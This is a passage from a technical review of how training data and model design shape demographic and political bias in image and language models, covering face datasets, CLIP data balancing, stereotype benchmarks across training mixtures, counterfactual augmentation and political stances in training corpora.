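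Researchers also have better test data than in 2018. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) introduced FHIBE, Sony AI's set of 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. The people in it gave consent, received payment and reported their own pronouns and ancestry. Most of the 27 earlier datasets compared with FHIBE came from the web, and the creators of seven had withdrawn them. FHIBE aims to cover a wide range of people rather than match the makeup of the world's population, and 44.7% of its images come from Africa and 4.4% from Europe. Even so, half of its 1,234 combinations of age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone contain nine images or fewer.

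Across eight tasks, such as finding a face or matching two photographs, existing models most often did worst on people over 50, people with darker skin and people of African ancestry. Some models differed greatly from this pattern. One face detector did worst on light-skinned people of African ancestry who use the pronoun "he", and another did best on people of the same ancestry and skin type who use "she".

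Three face-matching models were less accurate for people who use "she". Xiang and colleagues traced this to hairstyles, which varied more in that group. A developer could make the model less sensitive to changes of hairstyle without collecting more photographs of women. This matters partly because collecting photographs with consent is expensive. The team's photographs cost $10.75 each on average, excluding about $450,000 in fixed costs. Developers train large image-text models on billions of photographs, and one billion at that price would cost $10.75 billion.

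### The dispute over PULSE

In June 2020 a program called PULSE, from Duke University, turned a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama into a sharp picture of a white man. PULSE searches the outputs of a separate face generator for a sharp face that would produce the same pixelated image. Many different faces could produce that image, so PULSE cannot recover the original one. The generator was trained on Flickr-Faces-HQ, a collection of 70,000 photographs in which most people are white.

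Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, blamed the training photographs and wrote that the same system would make everyone look African if it were trained on pictures from Senegal. Timnit Gebru, then co-leader of Google's Ethical AI team, replied that the harms of machine learning could not be reduced to biased datasets, and that many scholars had already tried to explain this. LeCun later wrote that his remark was about this one system and that bias has other sources too.

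The training data probably explain why PULSE's wrong faces were white. But the Senegalese dataset in LeCun's example would have moved the errors to other people rather than removing them. Flickr-Faces-HQ also contains Black people, and a generator trained on it can draw them. However, PULSE returned only one of the many faces that would have fitted the input, and a search that favours typical faces can leave out a minority more completely than the data do. Gebru's objection was broader, since even a perfectly accurate face recognition system can do harm if someone uses it for surveillance.

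Sara Hooker, then at Google, argued on technical grounds in *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* (2021) that a model's design also contributes to bias. One example is compression, in which developers delete many of a network's parameters so that it can run on a phone. Average accuracy hardly changes, but errors rise disproportionately on the kinds of example that were rare in training. Training methods that protect privacy can have a similar effect, because they limit how much a model learns from any one example. In both cases the gap in accuracy between common and rare examples grows, although the data stay the same. Hooker accepted that data matter, since errors rise most on examples that are rare in them, but argued that developers can seldom repair a dataset completely and that they also choose the model's design.

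### Changing only the training data

In *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms*, Bahiru, Sinshaw and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the bias comes from the training data. They trained the same small image model on two public face collections, UTKFace and FairFace, and on BalancedFace, which they assembled to even out the number of faces across 189 combinations of age, race and sex. The table gives the percentage of each group that the model classified correctly.

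| Training data | White women | White men | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | 83.0 | 80.1 | 55.0 | 92.5 |
| FairFace | 79.2 | 74.7 | 65.0 | 75.8 |
| BalancedFace | 78.5 | 76.0 | 72.1 | 73.5 |

The accuracy gap between White and Black women shrank from 28 points with UTKFace to 6.4 with BalancedFace, but accuracy for Black men fell by 19 points. Averaged over the two sexes, accuracy on Black faces was 73.8% with UTKFace and 72.8% with BalancedFace. The UTKFace model tended to classify Black faces as male. Training on BalancedFace removed that tendency but did not make the model better at telling Black men and women apart. The comparison is a little uncertain because Bahiru and colleagues appear to have tested each model on images held back from its own dataset, so the test images may have differed as well as the training data.

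Balancing the training data has less consistent effects in face recognition, which matches photographs of the same person. Huber, Boutros and Damer (2025), in *Frequency Matters*, trained one model on equal numbers of African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian people, and four others, each with one group left out. The model trained on all four groups had the highest average accuracy, 93.98%, but it also had a third more training images than the others. *Frequency Matters* also cites earlier experiments in which balancing men and women in the training data did not necessarily reduce the gap in accuracy between them, and other work that traced part of that gap to hairstyles, make-up and facial hair.

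Equal numbers of images per group may also be too crude a target. *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* (2025) argues that the images within one ethnic group do not all help a model equally, and proposes balancing by continuous scores instead of labels. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) trains models on 1.3 million images already balanced across four ethnic groups, and still adds a training technique to reduce bias.

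### How a model can amplify a balanced dataset

Tianlu Wang and colleagues found a more basic obstacle in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2019). They trained models to label objects in one collection of everyday photographs and activities in another. Then they trained a second program to guess, from the labels alone, whether the person in a photograph was a man or a woman. If it guessed better from the model's labels than from the true ones, the model had amplified the link between labels and gender. To make the comparison fair, they first added random errors to the true labels until those were as inaccurate as the model's.

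The models amplified the link between labels and gender. Wang and colleagues then selected photographs so that each label appeared about equally often with men and with women, and trained again, but the amplification was about as large as before.

This can happen because a photograph contains much more than its labels describe. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women in a dataset are cooking, so the label "cooking" is balanced between them. Unlabelled children appear in the background of 60 of the women's photographs and 20 of the men's. If children are rare in the other photographs, a model will learn to treat a child as a sign of cooking. If it relied on this sign alone, it would label 60 of the women as cooking and only 20 of the men.

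Balancing children as well would remove this route, but aprons, furniture and lighting might provide others. Wang and colleagues instead trained the model to discard information about gender from its internal representation of the picture. This reduced the amplification and kept most of the accuracy.

### Balancing the data behind CLIP

Labels are a bigger problem for models that learn from captions, which can mention anything. OpenAI's CLIP (2021) is the standard example. It consists of two networks, one that turns an image into a vector and one that does the same for a text. Training shows it a batch of images and their captions, and raises the probability of matching each image with its own caption. For an image vector v and caption vectors t₁ to tₙ, the probability of caption k is

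pₖ = exp(v·tₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(v·tⱼ / T)

where T is a temperature that the model learns. CLIP can then classify pictures without further training: one writes the possible labels as texts and sees which fits best.

CLIP learns social associations the same way it learns what a dog looks like. When Xiang and colleagues gave CLIP a choice of gendered and neutral descriptions, it chose a neutral one with a probability of 0.69 for people who use "he" and 0.38 for people who use "she". It also linked people of African or Asian ancestry with rural scenes.

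Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, trained more than 150 CLIP models at Google DeepMind to test how much balancing the data helps. They distinguish two biases. **Representation bias** is the largest difference between a group's share of the data and a chosen target share. If the target is half men and half women and 80% of the images show men, the representation bias is 0.3. **Association bias** is the largest difference in how often a label occurs with and without a given attribute. If 9% of the men and 2% of the women in a dataset are pilots, the association bias for pilots is 0.07. A dataset with equal numbers of men and women can still have association bias, for example if all the pilots in it are men.

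Their algorithm, Multi-Modal Moment Matching (M4), gives every image-text pair a weight q between 0 and 1, the probability of keeping it. Let s be 1 if the person is a woman and 0 if not, π the target share of women, and y 1 if the person has a certain occupation. M4 looks for weights that bring two averages close to zero:

E[q(s − π)] ≈ 0 and E[q(s − π)y] ≈ 0

The first condition gives women their target share of the whole dataset, and the second gives them the same share of each occupation. Suppose a dataset has 700 men, including 90 pilots, and 300 women, including 10 pilots, and the target is one half. One solution keeps all the women, 10 of the 90 male pilots and 290 of the 610 other men. That leaves 300 men and 300 women, with 10 pilots in each group.

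When several solutions exist, M4 uses weights close to the average to distort the dataset as little as possible. When conditions cannot all hold at once, it turns them into penalties. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues could keep about 90% of WebLI, their dataset of web images and captions. They inferred gender and occupation separately from the image and from the text, and removed the links between gender and occupation in every combination of image and text.

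The researchers also tried a second version that broke the links between gender and a list of related things, such as computers and briefcases. A cockpit resembles a machine, and if machines appear mostly with men elsewhere in the data, CLIP may connect pilots with men even when gender is balanced among pilots.

Each main model was trained on a billion image-text pairs. To measure representation bias, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues had the models choose between "man" and "woman" for 8,000 general photographs, most of which give no reason to prefer either. Balancing the data reduced the models' tendency to favour one sex, and including the related things in the balancing often reduced it further. Training on more data of the same composition did not reduce it. The tendency depended heavily on the data used last in training, and using balanced data for only the final 10% of training gave most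 of the benefit.

Association bias was harder to correct. Balancing gender against occupation reduced it, but also balancing the related things made the result worse, probably because the extra conditions conflicted with the original ones. The bias fell gradually as the share of training on balanced data increased, whether that data came first or last. A developer can therefore correct representation bias with a short final stage, but needs balanced data from the start to have much effect on associations. Without balancing, longer training increased association bias, as one would expect if the model was learning its data more closely.

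Balancing had a mixed effect on general quality. It improved object classification but worsened retrieval, the task of matching images with captions. M4 removes mostly images of people, because only they have a gender to balance. Common classification tests contain few people, while more than 40% of the images in COCO, a standard retrieval test, show them.

The loss disappeared in a later experiment with SigLIP, a successor to CLIP. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues discarded pairs whose caption fitted the image poorly, then trained on 10 billion examples. Balancing raised the share of COCO images for which the right caption was among the model's top five from 86.0% to 87.1%, and raised accuracy on ImageNet from 77.0% to 77.5%. The filter, the model design and the amount of training all differed from the earlier experiments, so it is unclear which of them removed the loss.

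Much of the association bias remained after balancing. The test gave the SigLIP model one picture of a man and one of a woman, and the model had to match one of them to an occupation. For the most skewed occupation, the gap between how often it chose the man and how often it chose the woman fell from 38.8 to 29.9 points on one set of faces, from 38.2 to 33.7 on another, and from 28.4 to 20.5 on a set of everyday scenes. A gap of 29.9 points means the model still chose one sex about 65% of the time. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues conclude that balancing is worthwhile but has to be combined with other methods. They did not test image generators, which might respond differently.

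### Filtering, scale and cultural coverage

The quality filter in the SigLIP experiment uses an existing model to score how well a caption fits its image. If that model was trained on few images of a certain festival dress or cooking pot, it may give a correct caption a low score, and the next model will then be trained on even fewer. This drawback hardly shows up on tests like ImageNet and COCO.

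*Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025), by several of the same Google DeepMind researchers, found evidence that filtering by a model such as CLIP, which usually improves standard scores, could reduce the range of cultures in the data even when the dataset was very large. Pouget and colleagues had reported a similar effect from filtering by language in *No Filter* (2024). Keeping only English captions made models worse at recognising objects in poorer households and landmarks around the world, even though it improved their scores on the usual Western tests. Training on worldwide data first and on English data afterwards avoided most of this trade-off.

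The 2025 study also found that going from 10 billion to 100 billion image-text pairs brought little improvement on Western-oriented tests but clearer gains on tests of cultural diversity and in less common languages. In the California census experiment, by contrast, five times as many people in the same proportions made no reliable difference. A linear regression on nine facts learns little more after 30,000 people. An image-text model has to learn each unfamiliar object separately, and an object that appears in one picture in a hundred million turns up 100 times in 10 billion pictures and 1,000 times in 100 billion.

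## Social stereotypes across 25 mixtures of training text

Balancing CLIP's training photographs weakened the model's link between gender and occupation but left much of it in place. Stereotypes are harder to locate in text, because one may consist only of two words that appear together slightly too often across millions of pages. Developers can easily change how much text comes from each source, but the effect on such associations is less obvious. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained on 25 mixtures of text and followed other models from the start of training to the end.

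### From sentence pairs to a stereotype score

Yahia and colleagues used 2,106 items from StereoSet and a similar test called CrowS-Pairs. The version of CrowS-Pairs they used has 1,677 pairs of sentences that differ in a few words, such as a claim that old people can't learn new tricks and the same claim about young people. A language model gives every sentence a probability, the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model prefers the stereotype if

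log P(stereotype) / length > log P(alternative) / length

where each length is that of the sentence concerned, in bytes. Both tests report these preferences as a percentage, so a slight one counts as much as a strong one.

An untrained model can score far from 50%, the supposedly neutral score. Before training, Pythia 1B scored 44% on CrowS-Pairs overall, 58% on the gender pairs and 22% on the pairs about sexual orientation. An untrained model gives every token roughly the same probability, so it probably just rates whichever sentence has fewer tokens for its length as more likely. By the end of training, the score for sexual orientation had risen to 46%, while the score for gender was still 58%. The 46% looks like a slight lean against stereotypes, but the model had moved a long way towards them during training. Changes in the score are therefore more informative than its distance from 50%.

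To connect the scores with the data, Yahia and colleagues counted how often words occur within 40 words of each other in samples of the training text. They used pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(u, v) = log₂ [P(u, v) / (P(u) P(v))]

PMI is 0 if two words appear together as often as chance predicts, and 1 if they do so twice as often. In one test item, Italy is full of lazy people, and in its counterpart they are diligent. If "lazy" appeared near "Italy" twice as often as expected and "diligent" appeared as often as expected, the difference in PMI would be 1, in favour of the stereotype.

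Across the items, a larger difference in PMI correlated with a stronger preference for the stereotype, even after Yahia and colleagues adjusted for word frequency and sentence length. The correlation was absent in untrained models but became reliable after 2,000 training steps in both Pythia 1B and OLMo 2 1B, a one-billion-parameter model from the generation before OLMo 3.

OLMo 2 1B acquired most of its measured bias within the first 130,000 steps, or about 7% of pretraining. In a separate run with more frequent checkpoints, its CrowS-Pairs score rose from 46% to 54% in the first 5,000 steps and reached 58% by step 20,000. The model's general ability to predict text improved over the same period. Yahia and colleagues suggest that stereotypes are frequent word patterns, which a model learns in the same way as the patterns that make it fluent. The overall bias scores then stayed fairly level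 through the rest of pretraining and through post-training.

### Comparing 25 recipes

To compare training data, Yahia and colleagues used DataDecide, a public collection of models that differ only in their training text. Each of the 25 models has one billion parameters and learned from 100 billion tokens. Some of the mixtures combine Dolma 1.7, which includes web pages, Reddit posts, code and scientific papers, with DCLM-Baseline, which consists of web pages that a quality classifier selected. The table gives the percentage of items on which each model preferred the stereotype.

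| Training text | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma only | 60.97 | 56.17 |
| 25% DCLM, 75% Dolma | 61.82 | 57.66 |
| 50% DCLM, 50% Dolma | 61.40 | 58.56 |
| 75% DCLM, 25% Dolma | 63.49 | 58.62 |
| DCLM only | 61.92 | 59.15 |

On StereoSet, scores showed no steady trend, and the mixture with 75% DCLM scored higher than either corpus alone. On CrowS-Pairs, the score rose with every increase in DCLM. The conclusion about mixing the two corpora therefore depends on the test.

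Removing a source had similarly mixed effects. Removing Reddit from Dolma moved the model's gender scores closer to 50% on both tests, but raised its race score on one test and lowered it on the other. The overall scores changed by less than a point.

Quality filters also had different effects on different corpora. Yahia and colleagues looked at models trained on only the 10% of documents that a classifier ranked highest. This filter raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.70 points for a web corpus called Falcon+CC but lowered it by 1.85 points for DCLM, which had already been through a similar filter. The StereoSet score rose by 2 points for Falcon+CC and 1 point for DCLM.

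Some of these differences are probably due to chance. Training starts from random parameters and presents the text in a random order, and a number called the seed fixes both. Yahia and colleagues therefore also tested ten copies of Pythia 410M that differ only in their seeds. The table compares the standard deviation of the ten copies' scores, in percentage points, with that of the 25 recipes' scores.

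| Items | Number | Ten seeds | 25 recipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs, all | 1,677 | 1.21 | 1.77 |
| CrowS-Pairs, gender | 320 | 1.31 | 2.76 |
| CrowS-Pairs, race | 508 | 2.25 | 2.28 |
| CrowS-Pairs, physical appearance | 72 | 5.91 | 3.93 |
| StereoSet, all | 2,106 | 0.84 | 1.14 |
| StereoSet, gender | 255 | 1.36 | 1.65 |
| StereoSet, race | 962 | 1.10 | 1.76 |
| StereoSet, profession | 810 | 1.16 | 0.84 |

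If seeds affect the DataDecide models as much as they affect the smaller Pythia models, seeds would account for about half of the variance between recipes in the overall scores. For race on CrowS-Pairs and profession on StereoSet, changing the recipe made no more difference than changing the seed. The recipe mattered most for gender on CrowS-Pairs.

By the same figures, two models that differ only in their seeds would typically be about 1.2 points apart on StereoSet and 1.7 on CrowS-Pairs (the standard deviation times √2). The 0.95-point gap between Dolma and DCLM on StereoSet is smaller than that. The 75% mixture is 2.5 points above Dolma, which would be notable if it were the only comparison planned, but is less so because it is the most striking of many. Yahia and colleagues had only one model per recipe, so they could not check whether the result would recur with another seed.

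Training only on the 3% of DCLM that another classifier rated most educational lowered the CrowS-Pairs score from 59.15% to 52.00%, the lowest of all 25 mixtures and too large a drop for random seeds to explain. Keeping 10% gave 55.40%. StereoSet scores also fell, but only by about two points. Textbook-like prose may contain fewer casual remarks about groups of people. It may also leave a model less familiar with the everyday language of the test sentences, and a model that predicts such sentences poorly tends to have weaker preferences of any kind.

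### Rewriting an association

Changing the sources often does little because most sources share the same stereotypes. Suppose 90% of the nurses in one corpus are called "she", and 80% in another. Any mixture of the two will have between 80% and 90%, so dropping either corpus cannot bring the figure near 50%. Changing the sources also changes the topics, style and vocabulary, each of which can raise the scores on some test items and lower them on others.

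Editing the sentences avoids both problems. If a corpus has 90 sentences in which a nurse is "she" and 10 in which a nurse is "he", adding a gender-swapped copy of every sentence gives 100 with each pronoun. The split is even whatever the original proportions were, and the topics and style stay almost the same.

In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) tested this on a small model that learns by filling in missing words. Its training corpus has about 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by age 13, and contains twice as many male terms as female ones. They added a gender-swapped copy of every sentence with a gendered term, which enlarged the corpus by about 59%. They measured bias as the average of the model's StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs scores.

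With the original corpus, bias rose early and then levelled off. Adding the swapped copies clearly reduced it, and four runs with different seeds gave similar results. The model was slower to learn some grammar but nearly caught up. As a control, Trhlik and colleagues duplicated the same number of random sentences without swapping anything. This hurt performance just as much but reduced bias only slightly, so most of the reduction in bias came from balancing the genders rather than from repeating sentences.

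They also found that deleting the toxic or hateful sentences, about 3.4% of the sentences in the corpus, lowered the bias score significantly. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences did not lower it as much. Removing Reddit from Dolma takes out a lot of harmless conversation along with the abuse, which may be why its effects were so uneven. When a larger language model rewrote the toxic sentences instead, bias fell surprisingly little, perhaps because the larger model introduced its own biases.

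The Pythia experiment shows that a model can lose a stereotype it acquired early in training. Biderman and colleagues made most masculine pronouns in the training text feminine near the end of training, in models of four sizes, and measured the result with CrowS-Pairs and WinoBias. WinoBias tests whether a model links pronouns with stereotyped occupations, using sentences such as one in which a developer argues with a designer because "she" disliked the design. The change lowered the WinoBias score at every size and barely reduced the models' general ability to predict text. The largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, went from favouring stereotypes to favouring their opposites, as one might expect from replacing most masculine pronouns instead of balancing them with feminine ones.

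In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) made a narrower change, swapping pronouns only in documents that mentioned an occupation for which the model showed bias. They then repeated a short stretch of early training on the edited text, using OLMo 2 models with one and seven billion parameters. The gap in accuracy between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped WinoBias sentences shrank in both models, for both male-dominated and female-dominated occupations. Nadkarni and colleagues conclude that the pairing of pronouns and occupations is one cause of the bias, but not the only one.

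Gender is the easiest to swap because English has pairs such as "he" and "she". It is less clear what should replace a reference to a religion or a disability, and some swapped sentences will be false. Trhlik and colleagues also had a language model randomly change references to race and gender throughout the corpus. This reduced bias more than the swapped copies did and slightly improved performance, though they measured bias with the same two tests.

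Counts of word pairs also don't show what a sentence says about a group. "White" and "racist" can appear together in a report of an attack or in a sentence denying that all white people are racist. In *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification*, Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a program to label each mention of a group in web text as positive, neutral or negative. They then discarded negative sentences until these made up at most 1% of the mentions of any group. The word "terrorist" became less than half as common in sentences about Arabs, while "generosity" became slightly more common. They did not train a model on the edited text, so its effect on outputs is unknown.

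### Pretraining data or fine-tuning data

Editing a pretraining corpus and training again is expensive. If the biases came from post-training, fixing them would be cheaper, because post-training datasets are small enough to rewrite completely.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested this by exchanging the fine-tuning data of two models. They fine-tuned OLMo-7B and Google's T5-11B separately on OLMo's usual instruction data and on T5's, with three seeds for each combination, which gave 12 models. They then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number in a question pulls the answer towards it. Stereotyping was one of these biases, but most had nothing to do with social groups.

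Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's 32 scores as a vector and tested whether the vectors group together by pretrained model or by fine-tuning data. They used the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when members of a group are close to one another and far from other groups. The score was 0.104 for groups based on pretraining, 0.028 for groups based on fine-tuning data and 0.014 for random groups. Llama 2 and Mistral models that other developers had fine-tuned on two shared datasets showed the same pattern.

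A silhouette score of 0.104 is low, so even models with the same pretraining differed a good deal. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and design as well as pretraining text, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these differences. To save computing power, Itzhak and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters and cut one dataset from 15 million examples to 350,000, which may have limited what fine-tuning could change. The experiment does show that fine-tuning two models on the same data does not give them the same biases.

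Yahia and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about stereotypes by examining the models' internal signals. They disrupted a model's processing of the word for a group, which weakened its stereotyped preference, and then restored the original signals one location at a time. Signals copied from the base model restored the preference in the post-trained model about as well as its own did, and signals from the post-trained model did the same in the base model. In three model families, post-training slightly changed the strength of some stereotypes, but gender stereotypes remained the strongest, followed by those about professions and race.

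Post-training can still change what a model writes. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, asked OLMo 3 7B for stories about people in 15 occupations without stating their gender. The odds that the character was a woman were 2.3 times the base model's after SFT and 3.1 times the base model's after all of post-training. Women were more common in the stories than in the US workforce for all but the most male-dominated occupations. But the ranking of occupations remained stereotyped, with secretaries the most likely to be women and carpenters the least.

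The SFT data do not explain this shift. They contain only 7.7% more female words than male ones, and most mentions of the 15 occupations refer to men. The base model also had a different prompt, the beginning of a first-person account for it to continue. That difference could explain some of the first jump, but not the further rise after SFT.

### Portraying a group as all alike

A model can treat a group unfairly by portraying its members as more alike than those of other groups, even if it doesn't attach any particular trait to the group. Researchers call this homogeneity bias. For example, a model's stories about White men might feature a chef, a sailor and a judge, while its stories about Black women all feature a determined nurse. Each nurse story may be flattering, but together they give a narrow picture of Black women.

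In *Token Sampling Uncertainty Does Not Explain Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models*, Lee and Jeon (2025) asked six models for 30-word stories about Black and White men and women, using 200 prompts. They used embedding similarity to measure how alike the stories about each group were. Stories about Black people were more alike than stories about White people in five of the six models, and stories about women were more alike than stories about men in five of the six. All three OpenAI models tested wrote the most varied stories about White men and the least varied about Black women.

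Lee and Jeon tested one possible explanation for the bias, that models are more certain of the next word when they write about some groups. They found no difference in word probabilities between men and women in any model, and no consistent difference between Black and White people. This fits earlier work in which raising the temperature did not remove the bias. Lee and Jeon suggest looking at the training corpus and at how models represent groups internally, but they did not test either.

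The stories from OLMo 3 suggest that post-training contributes. When Gadhia and colleagues stated the character's gender, the base model's stories about women were slightly more varied in meaning than those about men. After every stage of post-training, the stories about men were 0.7 to 1.0 standard deviations more varied than the base model's. For women, the increase was 0.27 after SFT and indistinguishable from zero after the later stages, so the stories about women ended up less varied than those about men. When the model chose the gender, this difference largely disappeared.

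Naming a group may therefore be part of the cause, since a model told that a character is a woman may write about her being a woman. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) reports a similar pattern in models asked to play people from different groups. Their self-descriptions as Middle Eastern and Hispanic characters varied less in meaning than those for other groups and contained more words that set the group apart. Adding more text about such groups to a corpus might not help if that text also dwelt on their identity.

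### What sentence pairs miss in assistants

People ask an assistant to summarise a report or choose between job applicants, and rarely to judge which of two sentences is more probable. Bias in one task does not imply bias in another. *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) tests OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on both summaries and decisions about people, and reports bias in the decisions but little in the summaries. The models generally preferred African Americans to European Americans but put other minorities at a disadvantage, so their decisions did not simply follow familiar stereotypes.

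Multiple-choice questions are closer to real use but can also give misleading scores. Yahia and colleagues tried a test called BBQ, in which a model reads about two people and answers a question such as which of them failed classes at school. The smaller OLMo 2 models strongly preferred certain answer letters whatever the question. Because the stereotyped answers are spread evenly over the letters, this preference led to bias scores near zero even in models that clearly favoured stereotypes on the sentence pairs.

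Most of these tests also name the group, but users may reveal their background only through how they write. In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) gave Meta's Llama 3 8B tweets in African American English and versions of the same tweets in Standard American English, then measured how likely the model was to apply different adjectives to each writer. The base model linked both very favourable and very unfavourable traits with African American English, and neutral ones with Standard American English. Three methods of training on preferences between answers barely changed this pattern, although they had more effect on associations with explicit words such as "Black" and "White".

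Barnhart and colleagues thought the shortage of African American English in the training data might be responsible, so they used GPT-3.5 to translate a preference dataset into the dialect and trained on that. Traits and jobs in general became somewhat more associated with African American English, but the overall pattern remained. However, the translations may have differed from what speakers of the dialect would write.

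Newer assistants make such associations too. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) tests seven models on Straattaal, a variety of Dutch associated with people from migrant families. When asked to pair words with names, all seven tended to pair Straattaal words with names common among people with a migration background. The effect was weakest in Alibaba's Qwen3-30B and strongest in larger and newer models such as Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.1. It grew when the prompt named the language varieties and ethnic backgrounds, and came close to the maximum score for the larger models.

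Part of this may be accurate knowledge of who speaks Straattaal, which a more capable model would be expected to have. Testing whether an assistant also gives worse advice to someone who writes in Straattaal would require comparing its answers to the same request in both varieties.

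## Political content in the training data of three open models

Most tests of language models' political opinions find a lean to the left. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025), which reviews such tests, reports a mild to strong lean in most leading models, especially on polarised topics. The training data are an obvious possible cause. But a political position is harder to find in a corpus than a link between "nurse" and "she", because people can argue for a policy without using any particular word. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) therefore used language models to classify samples of three open models' training data, and compared the opinions in the data with the models' answers.

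### Counting left- and right-leaning documents

The three models were OLMo 3 7B, Pythia 12B and Falcon2-11B, whose training corpora are public and do not overlap. Ceron and colleagues drew 500,000 random documents from Dolma 3, OLMo 3's pretraining corpus, and about 200,000 from most of the other datasets. They left out code, mathematics and non-English text.

Two language models, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, then labelled each document as left, right or neutral. Their instructions were to consider each document's vocabulary, the positions it supports and what it leaves out. "Neutral" covers both texts that take no side and texts with no political content. If only one model labelled a document left or right, that label counted. If one chose left and the other right, Gemma's label counted.

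| Dataset | Use | Left | Right | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| SFT data | OLMo 3, post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| DPO data | OLMo 3, post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

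Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset. The post-training data contained less political material, about 2.5% of documents compared with 5.4% in the earlier stages, but that material was much more one-sided.

The classifier missed left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones. On US news articles labelled by human experts, it found 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones. On 145 documents from OLMo's own pretraining data, it found 81% and 89%. The true ratios may therefore be higher than the table suggests. The classifier may also have labelled some neutral documents as political. In the news test, it did this to 14% of the neutral articles. Its error rate on the corpora must be much lower, since it labelled only 6% of Dolma 3 as political. But if it mislabelled even 1% of the neutral documents, they would make up about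 a sixth of the "political" total.

As a check, Ceron and colleagues looked at which news sites the documents came from. Left-leaning outlets supplied 84.6% of the Dolma 3 documents from 94 popular US news outlets. However, 74 of the 94 outlets count as left-leaning, so the figure would be 79% if every outlet supplied the same number of documents. Most of this imbalance therefore exists among the outlets before any developer selects text.

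### From documents to stances

A left-leaning document might be about anything from housing to foreign policy, so Ceron and colleagues also measured opinions on eight issues. Support for four of them counts as left-wing: more environmental protection, a larger welfare state, a liberal society and an open foreign policy. Support for the other four counts as right-wing: free-market economics, restraint in public spending, limits on migration, and law and order.

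The models' stances were measured using 239 statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries, which help people find the party closest to their views. For example, agreeing that childcare should be free for at least three days a week counts as support for a larger welfare state. Each statement came in six wordings, including a negation and a reversed version, and with 12 different instructions. The models answered every combination 30 times, giving 2,160 answers per statement. The average for each issue ranges from −1 (always opposed) to 1 (always in favour). A model that agreed with everything would score near 0, because it would agree with both a statement and its negation.

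For the training data, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini judged whether each political document supported or opposed each policy. The score for an issue is

(supporting − opposing) / (supporting + opposing)

In the Pile, 1,061 documents supported more environmental protection and 313 opposed it. The difference divided by the total is 0.54. On limiting migration, 459 documents were in favour and 533 against, which gives −0.07.

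All six datasets leaned left on all eight issues, though only weakly on law and order. The models mostly did the same. Ceron and colleagues then correlated each model's scores on the eight issues with those of its data. The correlation averaged 0.88 across seven model and dataset pairs. The highest was 0.96, between OLMo 3 after SFT and its SFT data, and the lowest was 0.66, between Pythia and the Pile. The Pythia result is not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.93. Ceron and colleagues attribute this to the model's many invalid answers. Pythia also slightly favoured limits on migration, which its training data slightly opposed.

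### How much the correlation shows

Each correlation uses only eight data points, and five of the seven pairings involve OLMo 3. The choice of issues is a bigger problem, because any source that leans left throughout will score high on the four left-wing policies and low on the four right-wing ones. Any two such sources will therefore correlate strongly.

A hypothetical model that gave the left-wing answer to every question, with the same strength on every issue, would have scores that correlate at 0.90 with the Pile and 0.91 with RefinedWeb, based on the published counts for those two corpora. Falcon2, which was trained on RefinedWeb, reached 0.88. The correlations therefore confirm that the models and their data lean the same way, but they are poor evidence that each model learned the particular pattern of opinions in its own data.

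The three models also offer little basis for comparison, because their pretraining corpora have an average correlation of 0.96 with one another. Testing whether different politics in the data lead to different politics in the model would require corpora that differ politically. Ceron and colleagues treat the similarity as a finding in itself. Developers filter web text in different ways, but this apparently changes the strength of some opinions and not their direction, which may help to explain why models from different companies have similar views. They also say that their correlations do not establish causation, and that changing the data might not change a model's stance in proportion.

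In *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025) used a larger set of questions. They asked eight models about 32 US Supreme Court cases, on subjects such as abortion and voting rights, and searched five corpora for documents about the same cases. The answers of two versions of an earlier OLMo model had correlations of 0.57 and 0.63 with the documents in Dolma, the corpus they were trained on. But six of the eight models' answers correlated significantly with Dolma and with two other corpora, although only the OLMo models are known to have been trained on Dolma. A correlation between a model's answers and its own training corpus is therefore weak evidence that the corpus shaped those answers, unless it is stronger than the correlations with other corpora.

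Xu and colleagues found no significant link between the models' answers and the post-training data they examined. Most models' answers did not correlate significantly with surveyed public opinion either, so they resembled published writing more than poll responses.

### Training on partisan text

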